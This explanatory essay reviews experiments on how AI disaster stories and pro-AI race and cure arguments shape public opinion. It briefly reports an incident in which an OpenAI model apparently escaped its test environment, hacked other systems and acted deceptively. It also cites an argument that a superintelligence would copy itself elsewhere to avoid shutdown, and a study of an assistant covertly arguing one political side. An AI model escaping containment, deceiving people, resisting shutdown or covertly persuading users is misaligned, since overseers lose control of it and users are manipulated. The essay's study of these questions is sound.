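Reactions to the July 2026 incident mostly followed what people already thought about AI, so it is hard to tell whether the story changed anyone's mind. Experimenters can test this by showing a disaster story to randomly chosen participants and comparing their answers with those of the other participants. Since early 2024, researchers have tried this with headlines about extinction, political speeches, and stories that an AI model helped people write about their own lives.

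### Extinction headlines and present harms

Some critics say extinction warnings distract people from harm AI already does, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three online experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening lines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they all sounded alike. Participants saw five headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, five about its present harms, or five about its benefits, while a control group saw none.

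The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe. On a five-point scale of how capable AI was of causing one, they raised the average rating by 0.28 in February and 0.25 in June, equivalent to about one reader in four moving up a point. On a ten-point scale, the rise in June was 0.31, but it was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so even if all of them were false, three or four would be expected to pass the usual test by chance.

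One result suggested that reading about catastrophe distracts people from present harms. In May, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 lower on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed significance after the correction. In June, the researchers asked every participant about every harm, instead of one harm of each type, and the difference disappeared. People thought present harms were more likely than catastrophes regardless of what they had read. This is good evidence against the claim that people who read about extinction stop caring about bias.

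But survey respondents can express concern about every risk at once, while legislatures have limited time and foundations have limited money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on human-like descriptions of AI, makes a similar point. It accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's result is evidence against the idea that extinction warnings distract individuals, but leaves open how the warnings affect funding and regulators' attention, which the people surveyed do not decide.

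Longer texts may change views more than headlines do. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 97 Americans before and after they read excerpts from three published articles on catastrophic AI risk. After reading, participants saw AI's effect on society more negatively and were less confident that testing could make AI safe. The evidence for a change was very strong on the first question, strong on the second, and inconclusive on a third, whether humans might lose control of AI.

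Hou and colleagues did not compare these 97 people with a control group, and they asked different questions about testing before and after people read the articles, so part of that change may come from the difference in questions. They included the alarming articles mainly to check that their method could detect a change. Their main experiment gave another 718 people neutral articles about chatbots or recommendation software, and varied whether the wording made the software sound human, for example by mentioning how it "thinks". The wording made almost no difference. Like the older research on vividness, this suggests that readers respond more to what a text claims than to how colourfully it is written.

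### What people say would make them act

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would make them most likely to take action, such as contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling, so they saw each message about three times on average.

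Messages about jobs came first and messages about children second. Those about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. Those about extinction came last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups, though people aged 18 to 24 put them fourth out of six.

All four authors work for organisations with a stake in the subject. Two are at the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public concern about AI, one at the campaign agency Blue State, and one at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They believe the extinction risk is real, so they had no obvious reason to want extinction messages to fail. But the result supports the strategy they recommend, which is to mobilise people over jobs and children and use the resulting laws against larger dangers too.

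The method also has limits. Asking people to pick the best and worst of four messages only ranks them, so the lowest-ranked message might still persuade people who saw it alone. Three messages about extinction are also a small sample. One badly received line about AI as a therapist pulled down the whole mental-health theme, and a clumsy line could have done the same to extinction. Finally, people are poor judges of what they will do. In a large experiment on AI and jobs, almost 43% of participants said they would sign a petition, but about 3% signed.

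Trippenbach and colleagues think extinction made a weak showing partly because nobody has lived through anything like it. If that is right, a real incident should persuade people better than a forecast, and focus groups in summer 2026 found that it did. The research firm Engagious played scripts to groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to show their reactions (*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests*, 2026). In July the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing and conservatives did not.

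In August, Engagious replaced the three executives with an account of how an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment, hacked other systems, including that of the AI platform Hugging Face, and acted deceptively. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Dangers that the July groups had dismissed as conjecture now seemed plausible. Participants also compared these dangers to *The Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Star Trek*, although the script's acknowledgment that the risk sounded like Hollywood may have encouraged this.

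These were small groups, and Engagious changed other parts of the script between rounds, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the incident. Participants may also have concluded too much from the incident, since a break-in is only weak evidence that AI could kill everybody. The July groups had supported all six proposed policies, including safety tests and a compulsory "kill switch", whether or not participants feared a catastrophe, so campaigners may not need the disaster story to win support for policies like these.

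### Experts and volunteers

People who know the subject well seem harder to persuade. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI researchers and engineers and randomly gave each of them one of four texts. The first was an excerpt from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which Field chose as a vivid and emotional scenario of the near future. The second was a summary of AI's dangers by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, and the third was an older essay about dangerous technologies by the computer scientist Bill Joy. The fourth was a *Wired* article that did not mention catastrophe, used as a baseline.

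Before and after reading, the experts rated nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". Their answers moved slightly towards concern, but the changes were too small to distinguish from chance, and the vivid scenario did not shift answers detectably more than the *Wired* article did. The experts found Russell's sober excerpt the most convincing. Asked what was wrong with their text, one expert complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

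Only 87 people reached the questions after the reading, about 22 for each text. With groups that small, Field could have reliably detected only a large difference between the texts. About nine in ten of the experts Field emailed did not respond, and those who did may have had unusually firm opinions. The survey makes it unlikely that one vivid excerpt has a large effect on expert opinion, but it can't rule out a moderate one.

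A public event at Harvard in March 2026 seemed to show a much bigger change. Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, then took questions from the Harvard physicist Greg Kestin and the audience for about 50 minutes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that the audience's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly bad rose from 50% to 70%.

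The increase looks larger than it was because people chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the researchers used the middle of each range as its value. A shift of one range was therefore enough to raise the median by 20 points. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people who answered both times, 54 gave the same answer, 29 gave a higher one and six gave a lower one.

There was no control group of similar people who answered the same questions twice without hearing the talk, so nobody can separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of sitting in a room full of worried people or guessing what the organisers hoped to hear. About 180 people came, so the 89 are about half of the audience, and some of those who left early may have been unimpressed. The speaker was also one of the study's two authors, though the survey was anonymous and Kestin raised counterarguments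 on stage.

The audience was not typical either, so the event shows little about how the general public would react. Before Soares spoke, 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. Their starting estimate of 50% was ten times the median that AI researchers had given in 2023, although the Harvard audience was told to assume that companies would proceed largely unimpeded.

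The differences within the audience are more informative. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. Ten people are too few to prove anything, but the pattern fits Field's result and resembles those found in larger experiments.

### Speeches for and against AI

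Supporters of AI also tell stories, about cures, new jobs and falling behind. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues compared hopeful and gloomy messages in the petition experiment mentioned above (*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, 2026). In autumn 2024, they gave 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy one of three invented political statements about AI and automation, or none. The optimistic statement promised higher productivity and new jobs, the pessimistic one warned of lost jobs and worse conditions, and the balanced one combined them.

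Among people who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points, the balanced one raised it by 4, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. The optimistic statement also increased support for tax credits for innovation by about three points. Most of the change came from people who had previously disagreed with the statement they read, so the statements brought opinions closer together.

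The pessimistic statement had no clear effect on people's willingness to sign a petition, and the other two reduced it by about three points. A speech can apparently persuade people that the government should act without making them more willing to act themselves.

The statements were about work, so the results may not apply to statements about catastrophes such as extinction. Participants also had to answer questions about the statement correctly before they could continue, so they paid it more attention than most political speeches get. But a study of a different subject found similar results. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, told some of their 2,142 American participants about ways AI could help the environment. Those participants became less supportive of regulating AI and more supportive of subsidising it.

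The August focus groups also heard a script in favour of AI, which did badly. Many participants did not believe its promises about longer lives, food production, the economy and endlessly patient AI tutors for their children. Engagious was looking for arguments for safety rules, so it may not have written the best case against them. Still, promises of enormous benefits and warnings of enormous harm are both hard to believe because listeners have never seen anything like them.

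### A disaster written for one reader

In these experiments, everyone in a group read the same text, but an AI model can write a different text for each person. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a system that does this and tested it on two subjects unrelated to the dangers of AI.

A participant first fills in a form about their life. The system uses it to write the opening of a story in which a disaster affects that person, and plans what might happen to them next without showing them the plan. The participant then continues the story for six or seven minutes. Whenever they pause, the system suggests a few words that they can accept or ignore. In one experiment, with 1,007 people, the story was about cuts to science funding that led to a 14-month wait to see a specialist. In the other, with 894 people, it was about hackers who attacked satellites and disrupted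 an ordinary day.

Some participants instead read an expert-written story on the same subject, and others used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The table shows how much higher people scored if they wrote the personal disaster story. The differences are in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers vary.

| Outcome | Compared with | Science funding | Satellite security |
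|---|---|---|---|
| How close the risk felt | Expert-written story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| How close the risk felt | Unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Support for the policy | Expert-written story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Support for the policy | Unrelated writing | 0.10 (could be chance) | 0.67 |

A difference of 0.54 means that the average person who wrote a satellite story supported spending on satellite security more strongly than about 70% of those who read the expert's story. For science funding, a difference of 0.16 puts that figure at about 56%, close to the 50% expected if there were no effect. The stories made both dangers feel closer by almost the same amount, but they changed opinions about satellite security spending much more than opinions about science funding.

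Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that people had firmer opinions about science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage. In that experiment, people who knew little about the subject moved by 0.32 compared with the expert's story, while those who knew more hardly moved at all. The two experiments also used different questions, so the researchers can't be sure of this explanation. If they are right, emergency scenarios are more worrying, because most people know very little about engineered plagues or hypersonic missiles.

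Many participants said the satellite story had made them realise how much they depended on satellites, for example to pay by card. That dependence is real, and learning about it is a reasonable ground for caring more. But other participants complained that the story did not explain how an attack would cause the disruption or how security spending would prevent it. Support for the spending rose anyway, although the story had not shown what difference the spending would make.

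The system also made mistakes that a careful propagandist would try to avoid. It mentioned a phone call to an aunt who had died, and one participant found the satellite story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". It ran on GPT-4.1-mini, a small, cheap model that companies have since far surpassed. The system mostly supplied places and events, and participants added the fear themselves. They accepted only about one in six of its suggestions, and those who accepted more were no more affected.

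Personal stories can move people without changing their opinions. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) gave American parents AI-written letters about life in 2050 under two climate futures. Some letters were written as if by a stranger, and others as if by the parent's own child as an adult, using the child's real name. Compared with a factual report, both kinds increased empathy with people living in 2050 by more than half a point, on a scale where a whole point is a large step. Neither had a detectable effect on support for climate policy or on donations, and the child's letter did no better than the stranger's.

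The letters also made the good future seem less likely, which might have cancelled out the empathy. As planned, the researchers counted only the 1,654 parents who had opened both scenarios, about two-thirds of those who passed the quality checks. Parents who received letters dropped out more often than those who received the report, so the groups may have differed in more than what they read. Most Americans also have settled views on climate change, as they do on science funding.

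Tailored stories are more troubling than these mixed results suggest, for two reasons. The first is that AI models are good at arguing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four experiments, with 18,978 conversations, in which AI models changed people's minds more than skilled human persuaders did, including elite debaters who had practised against the AI.

A story written for one reader is also harder to check, because nobody else sees it. Diana Griego could check the claim of 50,000 kidnapped children, and senators could check the claim of 50 foiled plots, because everyone had heard the same numbers. If a campaign tells each parent in a city a different story about their own child's school, a journalist may never come across a false one. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that someone could use their system to make invented risks feel personal. They told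 participants the general scenario in advance, and note that a less scrupulous user could skip that step.

Simple defences against AI persuasion may help. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), researchers warned some people before they talked to an AI model that would try to change their views, and the warning reduced the model's influence. This result supports requiring campaigns to disclose when an AI model is writing to voters, though campaigns that invent emergencies are also the most likely to ignore the rule.

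### How long the effects last

None of these experiments with extinction stories questioned people again on a later day, so nobody knows whether the added worry lasts. Battiston and colleagues did survey 2,991 of their participants again about two months later, and found no remaining differences in policy preferences. With about 750 people in each group, the follow-up could have missed an effect of three or four points, and Donald Trump had won an election in the meantime. But the larger effect of the pessimistic speech had probably faded.

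Repetition might make an effect last, as the theory of availability cascades predicts. The closest test is *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a field experiment in which an AI assistant argued one side of the debate over universal basic income without telling its users. It changed their political views very little. But basic income is not an emergency, and an assistant talking to one person at a time cannot create the impression that everybody else is frightened too, which cascades partly depend on.

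The best-supported finding so far is that reading about an AI catastrophe immediately makes people somewhat more worried about one, without making them less worried about present harms. They still think catastrophe is less likely than those harms, and say it is less likely to make them act. Stories about AI's effect on jobs can shift support for government action by several points, and personal stories can shift opinions further on subjects people have not thought about much. Even an effect that fades within two months could matter if officials act quickly. Congress passed the Patriot Act in only weeks, and some of its powers lasted more than 18 years.

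## Arguments that slowing AI costs lives or loses a race

Most of the stories in those experiments were warnings about AI, but people who want it to advance quickly also describe emergencies. In one, a patient dies a few months before an AI system would have found a cure. In another, China builds superhuman AI first and the United States can no longer defend itself. People use both to argue against rules that would slow AI, and the five questions apply to both.

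### The patient who dies waiting

The most quoted version of the argument that slowing AI costs lives comes from Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) listed causes of death that he said AI could fix, "from car crashes to pandemics to wartime friendly fire". He wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and called the deaths that a blocked AI would have prevented "a form of murder".

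He gave no figures for how many people a given delay would kill. Fortune (2023) responded by asking whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine, and about the lives that AI might end. The first question was a little unfair, because an open letter that March had called for a six-month pause on training any model more powerful than GPT-4. A pause on general-purpose models would also delay any uses doctors and biologists might find for them.

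The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has long warned that AI could wipe out humanity, has made the argument more carefully. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares humanity to a patient with heart disease who might die during surgery but will certainly die without it. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at almost every kind of thinking, could cure most of what kills them, including ageing.

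His first model is a single inequality. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average. If AI kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, whose chance of dying in a given year is about 0.07%, they would live for another 1,400 years on average. Let x be the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone at once. Launching then raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

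At a risk just under 97%, everybody dies in about 97 cases out of 100, and the average lifespan rises only because people in the other three live for so long. Bostrom does not suggest that people would take that bet, and he points out that few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. His later models therefore count extra years as worth less to people who already have many, and allow for waiting while researchers make AI safer.

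The table gives the best waiting time in the simplest model that allows waiting, for different starting risks and rates of progress in safety research.

| Share of the remaining risk that a year's research removes | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No wait | No wait | No wait | No wait |
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
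| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

The figures come from comparing the risk that a year's research removes with the share of people who die during that year. If the risk is 20% and a year's research removes a tenth of it, the risk falls by two percentage points. In Bostrom's model, 2.5% of people die over the same year, and four-fifths of them would have survived an immediate launch, so the deaths from waiting also amount to 2% of people. Waiting stops being worthwhile once the risk falls to about 19%, which takes eight months from 20%.

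The 2.5% annual death rate is too high for short waits. It follows from an average of 40 remaining years only if everyone has the same chance of dying every year, and most people with decades left are unlikely to die this year. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day amounts to about 0.8% of the world's population a year. At that rate, with everything else unchanged, waiting is worthwhile until the risk falls to about 6%, which would take roughly ten years instead of eight months.

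Other assumptions matter just as much. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* includes a case in which launching carries a 50% risk that research cannot reduce, and people value each later year 3% less than the one before. In that case, the best choice is never to launch if life afterwards would be no better than it is now, and to launch immediately if it would be twice as good. Nobody knows how much better life would be, or what the starting risk is.

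Bostrom's practical suggestion is milder than the 97% figure. He expects researchers to learn most about safety once they have the finished system to examine, so he favours moving quickly until it exists and then pausing before wide use, usually for months or a few years, depending on what tests find. He also warns that governments might impose a pause too early and lose public support for a later, more useful one, that a national security exemption might move the work into the military, and that a temporary ban might become permanent. He says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

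In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom does not think this disclaimer is enough, and worries that policymakers will read the paper as a recommendation. He objects that Bostrom counts only people alive today. Bostrom acknowledges this, and in 2003 he showed that even a very long delay could be worthwhile for someone who also counts future generations, if it made extinction less likely. Haggstrom's other main objection is that nobody has asked the people who would bear the risk. He would want a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone launched superintelligence. People's interests differ, since the old and the ill gain most from haste while the young have more time to wait.

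### What one rule would do to the date of a cure

About 170,000 people die worldwide each day, but it is uncertain whether or when advanced AI would prevent these deaths. A speaker could multiply that number by 30 and claim that a one-month safety test kills five million people, but this would be true only if the AI system ended all death on the day of its release.

Testing and authorising a medicine can take much longer than designing it. Moderna designed its Covid vaccine within two days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but American regulators did not authorise it until that December, after trials. Bostrom similarly doubts that AI systems just short of superintelligence would cut death rates quickly.

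An early delay can still postpone the final result. Suppose a disease kills a million people a year, and a safety rule holds up a new AI model for 60 days. If the cure depended on that model and every later step slipped by the same amount, about 164,000 more people would die. If there were only a one in ten chance that the cure depended on it, the expected toll would be about 16,400. That loss is serious, and advocates of safety rules should count it in C, the yearly cost in the decision rule. But if the rule cut the probability of a disaster killing ten million people by 0.2 percentage points, it would save an expected 20,000 lives. On these invented figures the rule is barely worth having, and slightly different ones would reverse that conclusion.

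Exceptions could prevent much of the harm from slowing AI. Regulators could exempt software built for a single medical purpose, or let hospitals and laboratories use a new model under supervision while testing continues. Neither would help much if the cure needed a far more capable general model that nobody had yet trained. Andreessen's phrase "any deceleration" allows no exceptions and does not distinguish a month of tests from a permanent ban.

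Drug regulation offers the closest thing to a record of what delay does, and it supports both sides without showing that delay is generally deadly or generally wise. In 1960 and 1961, Frances Kelsey of the US Food and Drug Administration held up approval of the sedative thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects in thousands of children elsewhere. In 1988, AIDS activists protested at the agency's headquarters because the same caution kept experimental drugs from dying patients, and the agency later created faster routes to approval.

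### The rival who gets there first

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the best-known version of the race argument in June 2024 in his essay series *Situational Awareness*. One of the essays, *The Free World Must Prevail* (Aschenbrenner, 2024), begins with the Gulf War of 1991, when a coalition with better technology destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31. He argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive. He writes that swarms of mouse-sized drones could find and disable an enemy's nuclear weapons, and that a lead of only months might be enough if AI quickly improved itself. He expects China to be a serious competitor because it can build power stations quickly and could steal American research.

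American officials have used the idea of an AI race to argue against regulation. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". The administration titled its AI plan that July *Winning the Race*. In December President Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, and justified it partly by the race with America's adversaries. In November 2026 he was still arguing that competition with China limits how far guardrails can go.

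Aschenbrenner drew a different conclusion from the same scenario. He wanted a long lead partly so that the United States could slow down, perhaps by six months during the most dangerous period, to make sure its AI was safe. With a lead of only two months, he wrote, there would be no margin for safety. Officials who cite the race to argue against safety rules leave out this reason for wanting a lead.

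He also thought that Chinese spies could easily get into American AI laboratories. If so, building models faster does not lengthen the American lead, because China gets the models too. Compulsory security standards would do more to protect the lead, although such rules slow companies down.

How much a delay matters depends on its length and on how close the race is. If American companies would otherwise finish first, by a margin equally likely to be anything from zero to two years, a one-month delay would let China win about one time in 24. A six-month pause would do so about one time in four. The scenario is therefore a strong argument against a long pause that only one country observes, but a weak one against a month of testing, and weaker still against most of the rules that officials were attacking. California's SB 53, for example, mainly requires large developers to publish their safety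 plans and report serious incidents, which takes some staff time but hardly delays a breakthrough.

If the United States and China both paused, neither would lose ground to the other. Aschenbrenner calls a safety treaty "fanciful", because each side would fear that the other was about to break it. Bostrom sketches a more modest arrangement in which the two countries suspend large training runs for a fixed period, while inspectors check that their biggest AI data centres are idle. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit nuclear missiles in 1972 while remaining bitter rivals, though satellites could count missile silos more easily than anyone can tell what a data centre is computing.

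The record of earlier race warnings is mixed. In the 1960 election John F. Kennedy campaigned on a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, and satellite photographs soon showed that the gap was in America's favour. But in 1949 the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb several years earlier than American intelligence had expected. A vivid account of defeat does not help anyone judge how close a rival is.

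Aschenbrenner also deserves credit for putting dates on his forecasts. The blogger Dubach checked them in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* and found them more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. Aschenbrenner had expected the government to take over the leading AI companies, but Dubach notes that commercial deals and looser export controls went the other way. The same week Trump signed the order on state laws, he announced that Nvidia could sell China one of its more powerful AI chips. Supporters argue that such sales keep China dependent on American technology. Even so, it is hard to believe that a month of safety testing would endanger the country if selling advanced chips to its rival would not.

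Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the United States would leak key breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months, according to Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). That period ended in June 2026, but the forecast is hard to score because a successful theft might stay secret for years. Lawfare pointed out that he was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund that relied on his predictions. The fund gave him an incentive to exaggerate, but also to forecast accurately.

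### Is the fear manufactured?

Some opponents of AI regulation say that some of the people warning about AI do so for profit. Andreessen's June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World* called the alarm a moral panic and divided the people behind it into "Baptists", who sincerely believe in the danger, and "Bootleggers", who expect to profit from the rules. The names come from the American ban on alcohol, which preachers supported and smugglers profited from.

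Elsewhere, Andreessen has written admiringly about availability cascades, in which repetition makes a belief seem plausible. His essay *Availability Cascades* describes the news media, politicians, activists and experts as people trying to start them. The essay does not mention AI, and its argument would not help to dismiss fear of it, because Andreessen writes that "you cannot judge the importance of a topic" by whether it has set off a cascade. He adds that startup founders also try to start cascades, since their job is to get a company and its product into everyone's mind. By that account, investors' promises of miraculous cures spread in the same way as warnings of doom.

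In October 2025, David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser and himself a venture capitalist, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He was replying to an essay in which Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). Regulatory capture means that an industry bends regulation to its own benefit, and Sacks blamed the company for state laws that he said were damaging startups.

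Clark called Sacks's attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Amodei also rejected the attack, and the investor Reid Hoffman defended the company (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Sacks used the phrase "regulatory capture" again in late 2026, about Amodei's proposals for compulsory risk assessments and outside testing.

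A law written to protect a large company would put heavy costs on its small competitors. SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed, puts its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so those duties don't apply to a new startup. That counts against Sacks's charge of regulatory capture, at least for this law. Other rules could still favour Anthropic, for example by requiring expensive tests that it already runs, and a reputation for caution may win it customers and recruits.

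Trump went further than Sacks. In September 2026 the Associated Press reported that he had called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". Three weeks later he announced a government AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force". In early November he told Reuters "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the country far behind China. Later that month he said AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that his government opposed "robust regulation".

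"Hoax" is a stronger accusation than "fear-mongering", because it implies that people invented the danger and know it is false. That is hard to reconcile with the behavior of many people who warn about AI. Researchers have given up well-paid jobs to do so, and Bostrom published his warnings long before there was an AI industry to profit from them. But Trump's change of tone does not show that the danger is real. Politicians adjust to events and polls, and he changed his position on regulation much less than his wording.

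A speaker's motive also doesn't settle whether a warning is true. Tobacco companies had strong reasons to deny that smoking caused cancer, but researchers proved them wrong by studying smokers. Warnings and reassurances from people with a stake in the outcome both deserve an independent check. Andreessen and Sacks have both invested in the industry that regulation would slow, so anyone who discounts Anthropic's fears because of its financial interests should discount their optimism as well.

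### Doubts that do not depend on motive

Other critics accept that the warnings are sincere but question the evidence for them. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in July 2024 that estimates of the chance of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. The estimates rest only on people's judgment, because extinction by AI has no past cases, unlike car crashes, and no agreed theory, unlike asteroid strikes.

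A good forecasting record on ordinary questions does not help much in estimating such small probabilities. In a 2022 tournament, forecasters with excellent records put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and AI specialists put it at 3%. If humanity survives, that outcome will be consistent with both estimates. Showing that 3% was too high would take about a hundred separate dangers, each also given a 3% chance, none of which happened.

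Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not restrict people's freedom based on such numbers, and should prefer measures that make sense across a wide range of estimates. Better defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases would qualify, because both dangers exist without superintelligence. This is good advice for choosing between policies, but governments still have to judge the odds, because doing nothing assumes that the danger is too small to justify even the least burdensome precaution.

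In the philosophy paper *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) set out three of the more popular objections step by step and looked for the weakest premise in each. Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the open letter calling for a pause, so the same caution about motive applies.

The first objection is that talk of extinction distracts from present harms and helps technology companies. Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence for this. They note that industries such as tobacco and energy have usually played down the risks of their products, and that California's governor signed several bills on present harms such as deepfakes while vetoing one on catastrophic risk. Narayanan once accepted a version of the distraction argument, but after Hoes and Gilardi published their experiments, he said publicly that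 he had been wrong and had changed his mind more than a year earlier.

The second objection is that AI is dangerous only because people are careless, greedy or malicious, so dealing with those failings is enough. Swoboda and colleagues agree that this would prevent many harms. But if every disaster counts as a human failing, the claim is true by definition and gives no guidance on what to do. Working out which failings matter most may also require studying the catastrophes that its supporters say people can ignore.

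The third objection is that humanity will have many chances to stop a dangerous AI. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, suggested in 2016 that people would notice a murderous AI and turn it off. Swoboda and colleagues reply that a superintelligence would expect this and copy itself elsewhere first. This reply is weaker than it looks because they assume the AI has whatever abilities it needs to win, as in takeover stories. They have a better answer about earlier chances, which is that people would have to recognise a dangerous system before building it and then agree not to build it. No leading company joined the six-month pause proposed in 2023.

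Refuting three popular objections does not show that the risk is high. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, come close to assuming that it does, since they sort sceptics by the type of mistake each has made. They promise at the start to reveal the critics' motives implicitly, but later take the fairer position that they cannot in good faith judge whether any sceptic has a hidden motive.

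People who want AI to go faster would also struggle to meet Narayanan and Kapoor's standard. There is no past case of superintelligence curing ageing and no agreed theory of when it would, so the 1,400-year lifespan in Bostrom's model is no better supported than the extinction estimates he weighs it against. The claim that a lead of a few months would decide the fate of the free world also has no past cases to support it.
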